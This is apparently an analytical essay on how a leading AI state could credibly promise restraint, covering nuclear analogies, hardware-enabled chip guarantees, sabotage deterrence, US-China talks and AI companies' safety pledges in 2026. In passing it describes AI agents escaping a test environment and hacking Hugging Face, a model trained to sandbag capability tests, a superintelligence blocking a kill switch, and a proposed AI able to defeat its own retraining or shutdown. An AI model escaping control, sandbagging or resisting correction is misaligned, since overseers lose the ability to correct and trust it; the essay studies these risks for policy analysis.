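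When both states' capabilities are public, a state that sees it is too far behind to compete may relax, but two states that see they are almost level may drop their precautions to get ahead. Openness is safer than each state knowing only its own capability, except in very decisive races, where the danger from close competitors is greater.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as research matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk and the United States was spending heavily. If AI follows the same course, rivals have more to gain from openness early on than when both think they are close to AGI.

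Their example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the late 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built more of its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The bluff evidently helped speed up the race. But the case is about the number of weapons, not careless development, so it does little to test the model's claims about safety.

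In their account, enmity depends on the size of the advantage at stake as well as on existing hostility. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks if its competitor for the atomic bomb had been Britain. But even bitter rivals are unlikely to take great risks over a slightly better fighter jet. A guarantee could therefore reduce enmity by making losing less harmful, even if the rivals did not become friendly. It would help most in decisive races where the loser's mistakes could also cause a disaster, since they find enmity most dangerous in those races.

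### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Critics of the nuclear analogy often point out that AI has many uses. A state that promises not to use nuclear weapons renounces a recognisable act, whereas the same AI model could help run a hospital, a factory or an army. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian uses look alike and depend on each other, so inspectors would need access to industrial and military secrets. Giving up frontier AI would also be a bigger sacrifice than giving up nuclear weapons. NPT members kept the right to nuclear power, but a country without its own frontier AI would have to rely on someone else's for the civilian benefits.

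Experts disagree about how visible progress would be. AI Frontiers argues that a superintelligence project would be fairly easy to detect from its computing clusters, electricity use and the movements of researchers. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, doubts that such signs alone would show whether computing power served civilian or military purposes. Both could be right, because outsiders can see a data centre without knowing what its models can do. A rival would need to know those capabilities to judge whether a country was preparing to dominate others.

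AI may also change the balance of power faster than nuclear weapons did. The Soviet Union needed about a decade after its first atomic test to threaten American cities with missiles. If AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors, a small lead could become a large one within months or years. A state that made a promise to a near equal might then no longer need the other's goodwill, and keeping the promise might stop serving its interests. This is known as a commitment problem. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time, which would make the problem milder.

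Governments control nuclear weapons, but private companies develop most American frontier AI. An American guarantee would therefore have to cover decisions that the government does not normally make. Mueller notes that the government has only limited influence over these companies, and that they have strong reasons to exaggerate what AGI will do because this attracts investors. These exaggerations can also frighten a foreign government trying to decide whether an American lead would be dangerous.

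There is also no agreed point at which a country "has" AGI. The NPT could use a nuclear test as its dividing line. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, in *The IAEA Solution*, add that a nearly finished bomb has little value, while partial progress in AI is useful immediately. Even the editors who commissioned the chapters by Fearon, Mueller and the others did not ask for a single definition of AGI. A promise that took effect when someone reached AGI could therefore cause a dispute over whether anyone had. Nuclear guarantees had some value despite vague wording, but the attack that would trigger them was usually easier to recognise than the arrival of AGI would be.

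Despite these differences, Hatz thinks nuclear history can supply useful concepts and warnings, including about policies that would not work for AI. For guarantees, the main warning is that a promise about AI would be harder to check than one about nuclear weapons and might have to hold while the balance of power changes faster.

### Sabotage in place of trust

A rival that doubted the leader's promise could instead try to stop the leader's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state that makes a bid for AI dominance threatens its rivals whether or not it succeeds, because it might either control a superintelligence or lose control of one. They expect rivals to respond with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks that damage a model during training to physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this response, it should deter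 them all from making a bid.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and claim that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and more openness about what happens inside them.

Their nuclear precedents for preventive action are weak. They mention the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and US deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and both countries built large arsenals. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence that states will use force against a dangerous programme, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

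Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He sees a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance that all three steps hold is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are personal judgements, but they show that an argument can be unlikely to hold overall even when each step is more likely than not.

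Delaney lists several objections. China might fear escalation, or expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models. It would also have no obvious moment to act, because the United States could increase its computing power in many small steps. And American developers might carry on in hardened or scattered data centres. Delaney replies that uncertainty can also deter, and that China could start with minor sabotage to show what it would not tolerate. Computing power is also currently concentrated in relatively few places, which makes it easier to attack.

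Another difficulty, Mueller's analysis suggests, is that the sabotage China is most likely to attempt may slow the race least. The United States could trace a missile strike on its data centres and threaten to retaliate, so China should be reluctant to launch one. Covert attacks are harder to deter but may do less damage.

A believable promise of restraint would give China less reason to attempt any of this. Delaney thinks such a promise could help a little, but doubts that anything the United States said beforehand could bind it once it had a decisive advantage. Leaving American data centres open to attack might make the promise more believable, because China could punish a breach. Mueller points out that leaving them exposed would also make it harder to deter a Chinese attack, and would be difficult to arrange across a large industry owned by several private companies.

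### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

In an article for AI Frontiers, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a country can hardly win a race to superintelligence even if it finishes first. It would have to avoid provoking an attack by a nuclear-armed rival, then quickly learn to control a system more powerful than its own armed forces. If it managed both, the small group in charge of the system could overpower Congress, the courts and the army as easily as it could a foreign enemy. The belief that superintelligence would bring decisive military power therefore gives countries a reason to race, but it also implies that racing is extremely dangerous.

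This argument applies best to governments that want military dominance. A company that expects to make money from its next model has reason to race even if it doesn't believe in a decisive advantage, and so does a government that mainly wants economic growth. A government might also accept the argument and still race because it thinks its rival will race regardless.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense if the rival is certain to race. But they find that certainty implausible, because racing makes the rival more likely to race, while cooperation or carefully designed deterrence could make it less likely. They also think preventive war is particularly plausible when a country will not or cannot credibly commit in advance not to use AGI to dominate others.

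## What could a leading AI state promise, and what would bind it?

James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* argues that the commitment problem, which also makes a leading AI state's promises hard to believe, can cause wars that leave both sides worse off. In his account, a declining state may attack a rising one because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect the rising state ever to attack. The rising state would gladly promise better terms to avoid the war, but no higher authority can make it keep that promise once it is stronger.

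Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If each has an even chance of winning everything, each expects 40 from a war, so both would prefer 50 in peace. But in a few years the rising state will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. The declining state would then expect to gain nothing from a war, so the rising state could take almost everything without fighting. Accepting a promise of a permanent 50 is therefore better for the declining state than fighting now only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the rising state will keep the promise.

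A lead in AI could shift power in this way. The weaker side would have the most leverage early on, while it could still withhold supplies or threaten force, but the leader would have to keep its promise after that leverage had faded. Ukraine had the same problem in 1994, when it gave up its warheads for promises that Russia could break later. A leader can respond by giving up some of its future advantage, so that others can still punish a breach, or by making the promise physically hard to break.

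### Keeping the balance of power

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for a British government research agency, Aarne and Petrie (2025) distinguish two promises a leading state could make. A balance-of-power guarantee is a promise that AI development will not greatly change the relative power of the major states. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the balance may change, but the leader promises that its AI will not threaten other states' independence or nuclear deterrents.

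The balance-of-power guarantee could take several forms.

| Form | What the leader gives up | How others could check | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training runs or total computing power | The benefit of having more chips | Reports from the chips, or tracking of chip sales | Better algorithms get more out of the same chips |
| Limits on what models can do | Any model above an agreed level | Standard tests of each model | A developer trains its model to do badly on the tests |
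| Shared models | Exclusive use of its best models | Other states run the models themselves | A state with more chips can run more copies |
| Mutual vetoes | The freedom to start large training runs alone | Chips need a licence from the other bloc | A state uses its veto in an unrelated dispute |
| One international project | National control of frontier AI | Proof that nobody trains frontier models elsewhere | A state runs a secret project |

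Limits on computing power are the easiest of these to check, but they would slow a leader without stopping it. If AI systems speed up research, a state with more chips can use them to look for better algorithms and so improve its models within the limit. Nuclear arms control had a similar weakness. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count, but they did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both then fitted more.

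A leading state could share a model without handing over a copy that others could alter or pass on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes "controlled deployment", in which encryption ties a model to particular chips in another country. That country could use the model in private, and the leading state could not later withdraw it. This would give the recipient more control than nuclear sharing gives NATO allies. But the leading state could keep its next model to itself, and if progress is fast, permanent access to an old model may not be worth much.

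A veto would go further towards solving Fearon's problem, because a laggard could still use it after falling far behind economically. Aarne and Petrie expect a laggard to trade its veto for a slowdown or a share of the technology, rather than use it regularly. They compare the arrangement to a less explosive version of the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The drawback for the leader is severe, because in the simplest version a rival could switch off much of the leader's AI computing, including chips that its companies and hospitals use.

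A joint project would require even more trust. Aarne and Petrie call it a significant political demand at present, and the Soviet Union rejected the comparable Baruch Plan for atomic energy in 1946. They also suggest that states could agree to keep their armed forces at about their present size, for example by not building huge fleets of drones. Outsiders could check compliance fairly easily, but the agreement would not help if AI gave a state a military advantage through better strategy, cyberattacks or persuasion, none of which requires new weapons.

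### Promising to leave other states alone

A sovereignty guarantee would require the leader to give up far less, because it could keep developing AI and growing richer. In one version, the leader promises not to develop technology that could defeat other states' nuclear deterrents. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, is a precedent. It also shows that a state can abandon such a promise, since the United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been.

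A treaty can ban missile defences because everyone knows what they are, but it is much harder to ban inventions that nobody has thought of yet. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) illustrates how badly experts can misjudge the pace of discovery. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex proteins in a regular competition rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years. The three researchers from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, write that no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might find.

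To check a promise about unknown technologies, other states would have to watch the leader's whole research system. Aarne and Petrie think this might become possible if AI systems on monitored chips did most of the research, though such oversight would still be very intrusive. A nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI could instead protect itself by developing more kinds of weapons, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. Generous and colleagues recommend this for the United States, but admit that it could start a destabilising arms race. If Fearon is right that even AGI could not disarm a nuclear power, the leader would give up little by making the promise, and nuclear-armed states would need it less.

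In the other version, the leader would promise not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons of any kind, which would also protect countries without nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie suggest that developers could train the AI in military drones to refuse to take part in an attack, and prove to other states that they had done so. They rank this among their most speculative ideas. The idea would also need a definition of attack, which is difficult because a strike on an enemy's missile base can be defensive.

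Both versions resemble a negative security assurance, though they cover more than nuclear weapons. They share its main weakness, which is that the protected state has no way to enforce the promise if the leader changes its mind. By the time a dangerous technology appears, the protected state may be too far behind to object effectively. In the earlier example, a balance-of-power guarantee would keep the rising state's chance of winning below 90 per cent, while a sovereignty guarantee would let it reach 90 per cent and leave the other state to rely on the rising state's word.

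Laggards therefore have good reason to demand a balance-of-power guarantee while they still have military and economic leverage. Leaders should strongly prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee, because it lets them keep most of the gains. Aarne and Petrie expect this preference to make leaders look for ways to prove they would keep such a promise.

### Access in return for chips or restraint

Countries without frontier AI can bargain with what the leader needs from them. An essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes that Britain, other European democracies, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan keep supplying the United States with AI chips and supporting it against China. In return, their companies would get American models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get access comparable to that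 of American forces. If the United States refused, the essay says, these democracies should be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead, though it concedes that this threat is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable.

The United States would give up little by keeping the promise at first, since its AI companies want foreign customers. Protected states would quickly notice if they lost access, but they could not easily tell whether American forces had a better model than theirs. The promise would be at greater risk later, if superintelligence let the United States make its own chips and manage without allied support. The essay suggests that allies make themselves harder to abandon by building data centres for American companies, investing in those companies and using their models widely.

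It also argues that access alone might keep these countries economically strong. This would happen only if most of the value from AI went to the owners of factories, expertise and established brands rather than to AI companies, and if most of those owners were outside the United States. If AI and robots could replace foreign factories and experts, access would no longer be enough.

The bargain resembles the American treaty with Japan, which exchanges protection for the use of bases. American AI companies now depend on supplies from some allies, the reverse of the American position in the 1970s, when South Korea depended on American reactor fuel.

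A leading state can also offer access to its AI in return for restraint. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, suggest that states could get subsidised use of leading models if they agreed not to develop frontier models themselves. This resembles the NPT's bargain, in which non-nuclear states get peaceful nuclear technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. However, an NPT member can own a reactor and store fuel for it, while a supplier of AI over the internet can cut a country off at any moment. Running the models under controls on the recipient's own chips would reduce that risk, so a promise to share benefits would be more credible if it included the hardware.

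### Chips that report on their own use

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse explain why AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear fuel. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a computation leaves no physical trace on a chip. Nuclear inspectors can also time their visits by estimating how long a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb, but nobody can reliably estimate how long it would need to produce a dangerous AI model.

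Ammann and colleagues have therefore proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, which would monitor all data and instructions going to and from the chip. This second processor could confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed size without revealing anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it needs to sign these confirmations, and could also burn out tiny fuses to destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure.

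Rival governments would also have to trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make one of the two processors in every enclosure, and that the device would lock if their results differed. Inspectors would watch the factories and take apart perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one of them. But a spy who wants to steal a model may need only one altered device, and the inspectors would have only a one in a thousand chance of examining it. The scheme would therefore be better at revealing a large secret training project than at preventing theft.

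States could use the chips in two ways. In a verification agreement, the chips would only report what they had done, and governments would decide how to respond to violations, as with nuclear inspections under the NPT. In a ruleset agreement, the chips would block forbidden computations, like the locks Kennedy ordered for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Kennedy's government controlled those locks, but changing the chips' rules would require digital signatures from all or most of the participating states.

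The ruleset seems a better answer to the commitment problem, because a state that grew stronger could not rewrite the rules alone. It could still leave the agreement by making ordinary chips, but that would take time and warn the others. The main danger is that one state might secretly find a way around the restrictions. It could then race while its rivals' chips were still locked, and refuse to sign the update that fixed the flaw.

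For that reason, Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would probably be more stable. If one side cheated, the other could respond at once with its own unrestricted chips. But both sides would have many of those chips ready, so the race that followed could be very sudden.

### When would cheating pay?

Aarne and Petrie support their case with a simple model of two equal blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them. If one cheats, the agreement collapses and both race. Winning the race is worth *W* and losing it is worth nothing. With probability *d*, the race ends in a catastrophe that is also worth nothing to either side. If the bloc that cheats first wins with probability *p* when there is no catastrophe, it should keep the agreement as long as

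*W*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1

| Value of winning (*W*) | Risk of catastrophe (*d*) | Chance of winning (*p*) above which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% |

Aarne and Petrie use the values in the second row as their main example. They base the 10 per cent risk partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With these values, a state would have to be about 74 per cent sure of winning before cheating made sense, and they think fast detection would usually keep its chances of winning below that.

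If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, a state cannot expect to gain by cheating, even if it is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/*W*, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/*W*. With *W* at 1.5, a risk above one third is enough, rather than the two thirds from their formula.

The result depends heavily on how much states want to dominate. Aarne and Petrie note that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put *W* anywhere between 2 and 10. At a *W* of 5, a state would cheat even if it expected to lose three times out of four. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3, the threshold in the main example would fall from 74 to 68 per cent.

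A more serious difficulty is that the two blocs may not be equal when they negotiate. Aarne and Petrie write that a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still want to join an agreement. But with the values in their main example, that leader would expect a payoff of 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, more than the 1 it would get from the agreement. The laggard would expect only 0.27 from a race, so it could make large concessions to bring the leader in and still do better than by racing.

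Concessions might not keep the leader in the agreement, though. If the leader continued to pull ahead, its chance of winning a renewed race would rise, and an agreement that was stable at signing could later become unstable. The chips could prevent this only if they also limited the size of its lead, as a balance-of-power guarantee would.

### Letting allies disable American data centres

The Forethought essay proposes another way to hold the United States to its bargain over chips. Allies could demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew their access to frontier AI. Alternatively, the United States could put its data centres where others could easily attack them, such as in space. The essay credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, and predicts that it will become realistic only after governments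 understand how much power is at stake.

The nearest nuclear counterpart to giving an ally a kill switch for the data centres is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept each superpower's cities open to the other's retaliation. The data centres would be hostages, as the cities were. A kill switch is well suited to the commitment problem because an ally could use it even after its economy and army had become insignificant beside those of the United States.

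But allies would have a credibility problem of their own. A Japanese government would have to convince Washington that it would destroy American data centres, even though the United States could retaliate and might be Japan's only protector against China. The threat might also stop working if the United States built secret data centres or if a superintelligence learned to block the switch. An enemy that gained control of the switch could disable American AI during a war.

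The operating licences in Aarne and Petrie's veto proposal would be a milder alternative to destroying data centres. Chips would stop working when their licences ran out, and the allies could renew the licences once the dispute was over. Allied leaders would find such a shutdown easier to order. The Pentagon makes the same argument for limited nuclear options.

### AI that would refuse to subjugate other states

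The Forethought essay suggests that if allies can't keep enough power to punish a breach, they should demand an AI that would not carry one out. The United States would promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, and it would bind itself by training its superintelligence to refuse to attack them or interfere with that sovereignty. It could still use the system to become richer and defend itself, so it would give up only the ability to conquer others. In return, other countries would cooperate economically, and they would have no reason to attack US data centres.

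The essay's author also raises the objection that an American government could break the promise by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one or ordering the army to destroy the computers it runs on. To bind the United States completely, the AI would have to be able to defeat all these attempts. The country would then have handed permanent military and political power to a machine, which the author says might seem insane to Americans. Other states would also struggle to check the arrangement, because they would have to judge whether people and other AIs could ever overpower the system. The author compares this to asking "who would win this civil war".

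In Schelling's example, an army that burns the bridge behind it also gives up an option in order to be believed. But the army gives up only its retreat in one battle, and its commanders remain in charge. The United States would give up control permanently, and nobody could correct the AI if its training had gone wrong. The protected states would also be in danger, because they would be relying on the same AI.

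A partial version is more realistic. The essay proposes that allies demand that the United States disclose the instructions governing powerful AI systems in its government, and that they argue that military AI should obey international law. An American president could still have the systems retrained, but that would take time, and allies might notice. The delay could give them time to prepare, as the year's notice required for leaving the North Atlantic Treaty does for its other members. That time would help only countries still able to act, so the essay urges allies to start pressing now, arguing that their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

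### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have started official talks on AI, but neither has offered the other a balance-of-power or sovereignty guarantee. Trump and Xi agreed to open the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models, a danger both governments face whichever country leads in AI.

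The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). On 25 September the White House announced it as the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two statements are otherwise nearly identical (quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Under both, the governments would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for AI incidents. On 28 September China's foreign ministry said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

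In November, Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

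The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline let leaders communicate in an emergency but did not limit anyone's weapons. An AI channel could be useful in the same way. For example, if an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in the other country, that country's government might assume the attack was deliberate unless it heard otherwise through the channel.

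Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is broader than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the talks included it (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

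Even a written and verified version would not guarantee sovereignty, because a human commander could still order an AI-equipped army to invade. It might reduce the danger of accidental war, but it would not ease China's fear of what the United States could do deliberately with a large lead in AI.

Meanwhile, the US is trying to widen that lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. *The Straits Times* cited an estimate that rented foreign data centres would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

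China's commerce ministry said the new limits violated the two presidents' agreement and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of curbs on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which American manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. China thus still has the kind of leverage that Aarne and Petrie expect a laggard to use to get a balance-of-power guarantee, but so far it has used that leverage to protect a trade truce.

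## How have promises about AI held up so far?

The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk, but American AI companies have been promising various kinds of restraint since 2018. The early promises were easy to make because the situations they covered still seemed remote. By 2026 some of those situations were close enough to test whether the companies would keep their word.

### Promises to stop, share and pause

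In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

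In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, OpenAI promised to feel no enmity towards certain rivals. A developer that would rather help the leader than beat it has no reason to cut corners on safety. But the promise covers only rivals that OpenAI trusts, and people mostly race against rivals they fear. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI. Experts disagree about how to judge both, so OpenAI could sincerely conclude that no rival had met the conditions even while one pulled ahead.

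OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. The obvious candidate to receive its help is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose. But the two companies compete hard for the same customers. Because nobody outside OpenAI can establish that the clause's condition has been met, nobody can show that OpenAI has broken its promise.

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, has a clearer trigger. A company would sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they became extremely large, for example more than 1 per cent of world economic output. That threshold is now over a trillion dollars a year. A court could check the company's accounts and enforce the contract, so the company would not decide for itself whether it had to pay.

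Sharing the profits would make losing the race less bad. In the earlier example of two developers, each did better by working carefully if its rival did too and its own enmity was below about 0.55. If a share of the winner's profits reduced a developer's enmity from 0.65 to 0.5, that developer would have reason to slow down. But a profit-sharing clause would not reassure a government that fears military domination, and no leading developer has signed one.

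In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, though the non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares. The cap followed the usual pattern of a commitment problem. It cost investors little while such returns were a distant prospect, but became an obstacle as OpenAI's value and need for capital grew.

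In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level of danger. Anthropic wrote the requirements, ran the tests and decided whether it had passed. It removed this pledge in February 2026, and by then it had not announced a pause under it. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on.

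That argument has some merit. In the same example, a developer with moderate trust in its rival should be careful only if the rival is, whereas Anthropic had promised to be careful whatever anyone else did. But the revised promise gives a competitor little reason to slow down, because it applies only when Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it is. The revision also shows how easily a company can change a policy that it adopted alone.

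### Letting outsiders in

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must improve their models more slowly. He promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company.

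An evaluator can tell others whether a company is keeping its promises, though it cannot make the company slow down. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators would watch models during training, follow the decisions about them and speak directly to employees. Anthropic announced on 18 September that the consulting firm Accenture would be the first. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but they had not yet settled many of the details.

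Accenture was an awkward choice for an independent evaluator. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic will pay it directly, though Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that independent evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition because it helps businesses use AI, including Anthropic's models.

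METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) said the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had recently become more open.

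Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators work on narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether AI systems covertly work against their developers. Its role is described in the most detail, and its terms differ from METR's at Anthropic.

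| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records that bear on agreed questions |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones, and METR can dispute them publicly | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
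| Veto over findings | None | None, but Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |

If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research is allowed to say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights to explain the limits of its work essential. They are valuable because readers can at least learn that something is missing, but they won't help with problems that no assessor has had the chance to notice.

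The other arrangements at OpenAI are shorter or narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Its role seems closer to a contractor's than an inspector's, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work.

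Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

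OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety, among them Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". He may hold a grudge, but the terms support him, because assessors need permission to talk to OpenAI's staff and few employees do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised.

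By early December, Anthropic had begun to do what it promised with one evaluator, and OpenAI had begun something more limited. Both companies will face a harder test when an evaluator wants to publish a finding that would delay a profitable model. The arrangements also do more to inform the American public than to reassure a foreign rival, because each company picks its own evaluators and the Chinese government has no say in who they are, what they look at or what they may publish.

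### The White House accord

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. The accord is voluntary and leaves the companies to regulate themselves.

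The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when administration officials and the companies agreed on one, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for keeping its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for these controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance. These deadlines cover most of what the companies promised, but none has passed yet.

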